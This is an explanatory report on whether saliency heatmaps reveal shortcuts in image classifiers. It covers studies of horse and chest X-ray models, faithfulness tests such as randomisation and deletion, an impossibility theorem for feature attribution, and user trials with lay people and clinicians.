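Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of it. Their program shrinks every heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares, links each one to those most like it and identifies separate groups. For the horse classifier it found four. In one, the model had responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it had responded to the copyright tag, one group containing upright photographs and the other wide ones. A person is still needed to recognize that a hurdle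 is a bad reason to answer "horse", but anyone can do so by looking at a few examples from each group.

The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had until then looked like the sounder model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded non-square photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. They confirmed it by padding the pictures differently, which strongly affected the network's classifications. This is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, at least when it appears in the same place in many pictures.

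### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results before they computed any heatmap, because the teams had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

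DeGrave and colleagues trained similar models on 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They trained others on X-rays from one region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, both sets of models scored above 0.99 on new X-rays from their own training sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from the other set's sources.

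The drop showed that something was wrong but not what. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also highlighted the corners of the picture, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. Converted from the log odds in the paper, the model's probabilities of COVID-19 were:

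| X-ray | With its own marker | With the other marker |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative | 0.0001% | 49.8% |

The marker, just a few letters, raised the probability for the negative patient from about one in a million to about one in two. Changing any part of a picture may affect the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive patient's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised the negative patient's score more. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered, although it comes from just one pair of X-rays. The model still scored the positive X-ray as clearly positive after the swap, so it must have used other features too. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised the score.

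Testing a model at a second hospital may not expose such shortcuts, because some also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning existed in both of their collections. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

In an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, Janizek warned that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. A company could therefore show a regulator five genuine heatmaps with brightly coloured lungs for a model that usually relies on the lettering. DeGrave thought that doctors had rarely or never used these models on patients. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical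 use, and shortcuts were a major reason.

### Covering the lungs

Some shortcuts have no location for a heatmap to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. The tint is in every patch, so hiding some patches doesn't reveal it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found a similar problem in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, where the diagnosis could be predicted from sharpness and contrast. It used models trained to detect particular shortcuts, and found no such problem in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

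In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out the part of the picture that a doctor would need for a diagnosis. If a model can still make the diagnosis, it must be using something else. This test requires neither a heatmap nor a guess about the shortcut.

The study used 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection and covered five conditions. Models trained and tested on X-rays with a black box over the lungs scored at least 0.74. Their lowest score was for pneumonia, on which a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.60. A radiology resident with five years' experience examined a sample of X-rays with the lungs removed and found two of the 35 cases it contained.

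The models trained on complete X-rays did better on all five conditions when the researchers removed the lungs from the images than when they removed everything except the lungs. With only the lungs visible, the models' scores for three of the conditions were close to chance or below it.

Part of this has an explanation other than shortcuts. One of the five conditions is an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the lungs are removed from the image, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond their outline. A model trained only on complete X-rays may also do badly on an image of the lungs alone because it looks unfamiliar. Sourget and colleagues say their method measures the risk of a shortcut, and that establishing whether there is one requires further investigation. The resident's results make a shortcut more likely, though a model could in principle be using a real sign of disease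 that doctors don't know about.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is sound either. The researchers also trained models to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc. Covering the disc reduced the scores to 0.58 or less, while models that received only the disc scored 0.78, as one would expect if they worked properly. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of pictures, the score rose to a perfect 1.0. The models may therefore have been responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap that highlights the disc shows where the model found its evidence, but not which property of the disc it used.

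### What a non-expert could do

Researchers used heatmaps of the horse and the X-rays to form hypotheses, then confirmed them by changing the images. A non-expert auditor would find changing an image much easier than computing a heatmap, which takes some programming and either the model's weights (for layer-wise relevance propagation) or many queries (for LIME). A journalist with query access and an ordinary photo editor could have pasted the copyright tag onto the car, or painted out the snow to test the wolf program.

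The journalist would also need a comparison, because a model may react to any unnatural patch. Covering 1,000 random patches requires a program, but 19 can be enough. The journalist would cover the tag in one copy of the photograph and a random patch of the same size in each of 19 other copies. If the tag mattered no more than the other patches, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Repeating the test on other photographs would show whether the first was typical.

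It is harder to know what to change. Twelve of the 27 students suspected the snow without seeing an explanation, but they all suggested other patterns too, and they had machine-learning training and only ten simple photographs to consider. For years, nobody guessed that a classifier was relying on the copyright tag. A heatmap can reduce thousands of possibilities to two or three worth testing.

An auditor who covers the whole relevant area of an image doesn't have to guess what else the model might be using. Clinicians have an advantage over programmers here because they know what a doctor needs to see. A radiologist who could submit X-rays to a model could black out the lungs and check whether it still reported pneumonia. If it reliably did so for only the patients who had pneumonia, the radiologist would have good reason not to rely on it, even without knowing the cause. The developer would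 have to find the cause to fix the model, and heatmaps are better suited to that.

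## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model

The researchers who studied the horse photographs and chest X-rays could check their heatmaps by editing the images and watching the model's answers change. Someone who receives a heatmap from a company may not be able to do that. Other tests examine the method that produced the heatmap. The first is whether the method's heatmaps depend on the model at all.

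### The randomisation test

If a method draws nearly the same heatmap after someone has replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a heatmap from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
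3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

They ran it on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. One of their measures checks whether two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order. Another, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the patterns in the two heatmaps patch by patch.

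The plain gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, gave very different heatmaps once the weights were random. So did Grad-CAM, which traces the answer back only to a late layer of the network and produces a coarse map of regions. But heatmaps from Guided BackProp, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed no matter how many layers were random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM heatmaps together.

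Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures. Their heatmaps of a bird still showed its outline after several groups of layers were randomized. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted in favour of "bird" might now count against it.

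An invented example with four pixels from a white digit on a black background shows why the outline survives:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient (trained) | Product (trained) | Gradient (random) | Product (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Digit | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

Both heatmaps are blank in the background and coloured on the digit, although the second network has learned nothing. If the colours show only the size of each share and not its sign, a reader would struggle to tell which heatmap came from the trained network.

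In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The network memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient's heatmaps again changed substantially, but Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

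Heatmaps that fail these tests resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. The structure of an image network helps explain this. In a simple one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on. Across a plain area such as a lake, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an outline, different units are on, so the gradient changes, even if the weights are random.

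These pictures are convincing because the things people care about in a photograph have outlines. Such a method's heatmap for the wolf program would trace the ears and snout and leave the snow mostly blank, because snow has few edges. A viewer would conclude that the program had based its answer on the animal.

### What a pass or a fail means

Later work has weakened the test's conclusions about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct heatmap and a random network's heatmap may both highlight it. They made a harder task by pairing photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided BackProp had failed the original test but passed this one, because it highlighted the espresso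 for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different flaw. A method scores well on the test if it produces a different picture each time. They proved that SSIM is close to its lowest when two heatmaps are unrelated, so a method that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

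They also showed that a partly random network can keep much of its old behaviour. Some networks have connections that copy information past a layer. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 possible answers still resembled the original scores. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too, but the test would penalise it for that.

Most of this team had helped invent relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, and versions of it do poorly on the randomisation test. That is a reason to read their defence of it carefully, but the argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless of who makes it. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the model does. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

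Failing the test is therefore a warning that needs follow-up on the task in question, and passing it is a very low bar. Researchers still use the test for new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Outsiders can run it only with white-box access. Published results for the same method help somewhat, but Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example shows that they may not apply to another task.

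### Deletion and insertion

Other tests change the picture instead of the model. In a deletion test, the examiner removes patches one at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranks most important, and records the model's confidence after each removal. If the ranking is right, confidence should drop quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the patches in the same order. Here, confidence should rise quickly if the ranking is right.

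The photograph used earlier to explain LIME had three patches. Suppose its formula holds for every combination of them:

probability of "wolf" = 0.05 + 0.70 × snow + 0.10 × face + 0.05 × trees

One heatmap ranks the snow first, then the face, then the trees. Another ranks the face first, then the trees, then the snow.

| Patches removed | Snow-first heatmap | Face-first heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
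| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The usual score is the area under this curve, which for the snow-first heatmap is

(0.90/2 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The face-first heatmap scores 0.68 on deletion, where lower is better. Removing the patches in random order would score 0.48 on average, so the face-first heatmap does worse than random. For insertion, where higher is better, the scores are 0.69 and 0.28.

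To remove a patch from a picture, the examiner has to replace it with something else. A black square may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may collapse whichever patch is replaced. Blurring changes the picture less, but a blurred patch of snow is still white. If the model relies on the whiteness, its confidence will hardly fall, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow will get a bad score.

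One response, described in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the training pictures and train a new model on what remains. Because the new model was trained on pictures with gaps, a drop in its accuracy means that the missing pixels held useful information. But this test evaluates the new model, and the original may have relied on something else. Few auditors could get the training data needed to run the test.

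### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the method of removal matters. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their model was a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and calculates how strongly each should influence the others.

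They compared seven heatmap methods and removed patches in four ways. They filled them with an extreme black or an extreme white, both outside the range of real scans, or with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth way, attention masking, makes the network leave the patch out of its calculations, so nothing has to fill the gap. These are some of the deletion scores:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
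|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All three heatmaps easily beat a random order when attention masking was used. With black patches, a random order did about as well as any heatmap, and slightly better than HiResCAM, probably because the patches disturbed the model so much that their position hardly mattered. An auditor who saw only the black-patch results would conclude that all the heatmaps were worthless.

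Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods depends on how patches are removed. The table supports this less well. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but they are never more than 0.01 apart, well within the margin of error. The disagreement between deletion and insertion is larger. HiResCAM and another method, Grad-SAM, were nearly level on deletion, but HiResCAM led by 0.583 to 0.525 on insertion.

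Looking at the heatmaps would not have shown which method scored best. In the malignant case shown, every method designed to explain a particular answer highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's heatmap was the most diffuse of these, yet Grad-CAM had or tied for the best overall deletion and insertion scores.

The scores also depended on which diagnosis the heatmap was meant to explain. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three possible diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that anyone presenting a heatmap must state which question it answers. "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" can have different answers, and a reader who mistakes one question for the other will misread an accurate heatmap.

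Poolpol and colleagues advise hospitals to test heatmaps numerically before anyone interprets them clinically, rather than judging them by whether they look medically sensible. For transformers, they recommend attention masking. Their evidence comes from one task and one model, which was right only 57% of the time. A heatmap should reflect even a poor model faithfully, but the methods might rank differently on a better one. Elisha and colleagues, who tested ten methods on several networks and datasets, report that trends stayed the same whether they replaced pixels with black, blur or noise. The problem may therefore be smaller for other kinds of picture, or for replacement values less extreme than those in the MRI study.

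### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

These tests check whether a heatmap matches the model, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the heatmap would reveal a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts themselves.

The researchers used hand X-rays for estimating the age of a child's bones, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added one of three artefacts to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH". They counted a model as relying on the artefact if adding it to other pictures switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if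 each of the three artefacts did so less than 10% of the time.

They tried three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four methods. The second was a score for how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as the wrist or the tag. The third was a list of the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

For the heatmaps, they measured the similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the artefact. On this scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays were:

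| Artefact and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, model that relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, model that relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture.)

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but failed to do the same for the blurred background. Blur has no outline or obvious location in the picture, and even someone who suspected it would get little help from the heatmap.

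The second row should worry an auditor at least as much, because heatmaps of the sound model highlighted the tag almost as strongly even though that model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better on the sound model (0.76) than on the one that relied on it (0.71). A regulator who saw a hospital tag highlighted and accused the developer of building a faulty model could easily be wrong. The tag is most likely highlighted because printed letters have sharp edges, which many of these methods pick up whether or not the model uses them.

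The usefulness of the other explanations depended on what the user chose to examine. The concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them, and they did poorly on the blur even when the user tested for it. The list of influential pictures helped only if the user started with a picture that contained the artefact.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the models with shortcuts, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not change the median in the heatmap group. That group gave the sound model a median of 4, with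 or without the warning, which was only one point higher than for the models with shortcuts. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the models with shortcuts, with a median of 2.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, provided the image contains the shortcut and the heatmap explains the class associated with it. People can also sometimes find a shortcut they didn't suspect. Nobody suspected that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, but the tag was common enough to turn up in any large set of heatmaps.

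### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than this suggests. They first criticised the measurements, using an invented example in which heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching a known artefact and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. The measure therefore barely separated useful heatmaps from useless ones.

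The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each artefact, researchers used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which kind had produced them, then tested it on the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 0.5.

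| Artefact | Heatmaps, flat shapes | Heatmaps, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole picture | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even when the picture contained no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would reveal the model's shortcut. A shortcut apparently leaves traces throughout a model's heatmaps that a program can learn to detect.

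This is a good answer to the claim that heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown shortcut, but it would not help most auditors. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it later had to detect, so its trainers already knew what the shortcut was. An auditor who has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it has nothing to train such a classifier on. The pictures were also far simpler than an X-ray. The two studies are compatible because one concerns what people notice and the other concerns what a program can extract after training on examples of the shortcut.

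### The impossibility theorem

All of these tests are experiments, so a better heatmap method might do better on them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that one popular family of methods has a limit that no improvement can remove. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

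They are **complete**, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output f for this input x and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

They are also **linear**. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the share it would have if its own function were the whole model.

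Both properties sound desirable. Now suppose someone wants to use a feature's share φⱼ to decide between two possibilities, for example that raising the feature slightly would raise the score or that it would lower it. The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, with part of the baseline lying outside the small range in question. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and to follow straight lines with a bend in them elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Then, for any rule that looks only at the shares,

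sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right about any model of one kind, and specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any model of the other kind. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

Two small models show how this happens. Both score an applicant by how many years she has lived at her address, with a baseline of zero years.

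model A: score = years

model B: score = 3 × years up to two years, and 8 − years after that

| Years at address | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 (the applicant) | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

There is only one feature, so completeness fixes its share at 4 − 0 = 4 in both models. The explanations are identical, but another year at the address would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. The share correctly measures the distance from the baseline, but it doesn't show whether another year would help her, which is what she would ask.

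A share of zero can mislead in the same way. If model B's score fell by three points for each year after the second, her score and the share would both be 0, although one more year would still change the result. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took shares close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that every such heatmap is wrong. The team also tested the methods on networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of pictures. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tables, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. On the pictures, every method was near chance, but the researchers tested single pixels, which is harder and less useful than testing a region such as the snow.

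The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution. The shares give the right answer for a model that only multiplies features by weights and adds them up. The plain gradient works for a tiny change, since the slope at four years is +1 in model A and −1 in model B, but it would fail for a larger change that goes past a bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and suggests giving shares to groups of features instead of to each one.

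The most reliable alternative is to change the input and query the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, testing a single feature takes only about five queries, so checking a specific suspicion takes far fewer than searching blindly for a shortcut.

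### What to demand before accepting a heatmap

An auditor who receives a heatmap as evidence should ask the company for:

- the name and settings of the method, the answer the heatmap explains, and the alternative or baseline it uses for comparison
- the result of the randomisation test on this model, with heatmaps that show positive and negative shares in different colours
- deletion and insertion scores over many pictures, using at least two ways of removing patches, next to the scores for a random order and for an edge detector
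- heatmaps by the same method for a model that is known not to use the highlighted feature
- heatmaps for pictures that the auditor chose
- permission to alter a picture and submit it again.

If the features are closely related, the auditor should also ask how much the heatmap changes when the company retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of all such features can be both faithful and stable, and includes a template for disclosing the instability.

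A non-expert can use most of these answers. They can see that a heatmap scored no better than a random order, or that it highlights the hospital tag on a model that ignores tags. The fourth demand is the most expensive because the company may have to train a second model, but without it nobody can tell from the heatmap whether the model uses a shortcut or the heatmap is raising a false alarm.

The company would run most of these tests itself and could report only the versions that suit it, as the column of black patches in the MRI study shows. The last demand matters most because it lets the auditor cover whatever the heatmap highlights and see whether the model's answer changes. If the company refuses, the auditor has to take the heatmap on trust.

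## Trials of heatmaps with lay people and clinicians

A heatmap that matches its model perfectly is still poor evidence if viewers draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers have tested whether they do in experiments with ten to more than a thousand participants. The results are easy to misread because "heatmaps help" can mean at least four different things.

People who see heatmaps for the wolf program may like them, finding them clear and reasonable. They may trust the program more, which researchers often measure by how closely people follow its answers. They may get better at predicting its answer for a new photograph, or they may detect its fault by noticing that it responds to snow.

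Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A false heatmap that traced the wolf's ears would probably make people like the explanation and trust the program, while hiding the program's reliance on the snow. An auditor needs to detect faults. Being able to predict the program's output helps with this if it includes predicting the mistakes, but greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

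### Predicting a classifier's answers

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. The participants had a technical background but not necessarily any training in machine learning. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's output for each. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in the other three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, made by the method that exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they were asked about.

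Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one photograph out of 14. The network was right about only six of the 14, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57%. The heatmaps did not make participants more confident in their predictions.

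Participants overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right about two thirds of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its answers when it had found the animal, 46.9% when it had reported one that wasn't there and 36.7% when it had missed one. They were worst at predicting its mistakes, which would worry an auditor most. The researchers did not design the trial to compare these kinds of photograph, so the exact gaps may not be reliable.

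Participants also wrote down two or three features that they thought the network responded to. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features were things that a heatmap can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. The share was 54.6% among the others, who more often mentioned the background, the colours or the quality of the picture. The heatmaps influenced what people noticed, which helps if the model relies on legs but could mislead an auditor if it relies on contrast or blur.

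### Recognising a wrong answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small online studies with 50 people each. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Many of the studies used a model that identifies bird species, because most people can't do this themselves and would have to rely on the explanation. The researchers also hid the names of the species.

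In one task, people saw a photograph and a Grad-CAM heatmap for a model's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With photographs of everyday objects, they believed 70.8% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

In Kim and colleagues' trial, heatmaps of birds barely helped people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers also conclude that explanations lead people to believe a model even when it is wrong. The trial doesn't quite show this, because no group judged the answers without heatmaps, and people might have believed the model just as often without them. The researchers left this group out because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the answers.

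In another task, people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different species. They chose which one they thought was for the correct species and which was for the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for each choice.

| Model's answer | Found the correct species | Found the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |

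When the model was wrong, people could often work out what it had answered, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct species. A heatmap may therefore contain useful information about a model's output but almost none about whether that output is correct.

The results for BagNet, another of the classifiers, are more surprising. BagNet computes a heatmap for each species, adds up the values in each one and answers with the species that has the highest total. Its heatmaps are faithful because they are part of the calculation. To find the model's answer, a person only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. People identified the model's answer 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked so similar. A faithful explanation can still be too hard to read. This might also be true of the curves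 in Amsterdam's welfare model, which nobody has tested on lay people in this way.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for dangerous uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their understanding slightly lower after learning their scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which people use very differently. The objection is fair for some of HIVE's questions, especially those about models that compare parts of a picture with pictures from the training data. It hardly applies to the task of choosing between four heatmaps, because that task has a right answer.

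### Faulty heatmaps next to good predictions

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants also saw a prediction from a fairly accurate model. Some saw one of three kinds of heatmap with the prediction, and the researchers deliberately included bad heatmaps.

The sound heatmaps came from the model that made the predictions, and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The spurious heatmaps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness the researchers had changed according to the person's age, so its heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps were not based on any model and highlighted blobs near the edge of the picture. Each group had about 83 people.

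| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the heatmaps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and sound heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps had a significant further effect. Another group saw no heatmaps and was told only that the model was called Pat and, like every teammate, wasn't perfect. This group's average error was also 8.0 years.

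Participants who saw random blobs still rated the explanations well above the middle of the scale for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable. Some participants noticed something wrong. One who saw spurious heatmaps wrote that they were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another, who saw random ones, wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising the face, but that the ages sounded mostly right, "so i sort of went with it".

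That second participant was being sensible. All the predictions came from the accurate model, so people who ignored a nonsensical heatmap and followed the prediction usually did well. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, so someone who spotted the fault could get the same score as someone who missed it. The trial is therefore better evidence that bad heatmaps don't put people off a model's predictions than that people can't recognise them. It also can't rule out a moderate effect on trust, because random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

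A company could also make the same heatmap data look more convincing by drawing it differently. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether the highlighted area matched the object in a photograph. The answers depended partly on whether the area was drawn as a solid mask, contour lines or a colour heatmap. People were more willing to accept an area that spilled over the edges of the object than one that covered too little of it.

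### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis, so they might recognise a bad heatmap more easily than someone guessing ages. The US Food and Drug Administration has relied on this, calling on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

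*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

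The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with predictions from a model. The predictions for three of the six were deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density indicates a patient's age.

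| Predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard ones raised it. Clinicians who saw heatmaps with the biased predictions were about two percentage points more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone, but this difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless here. But they didn't undo the harm, since even with heatmaps, clinicians who saw biased predictions were about nine points less accurate than they had been on their own.

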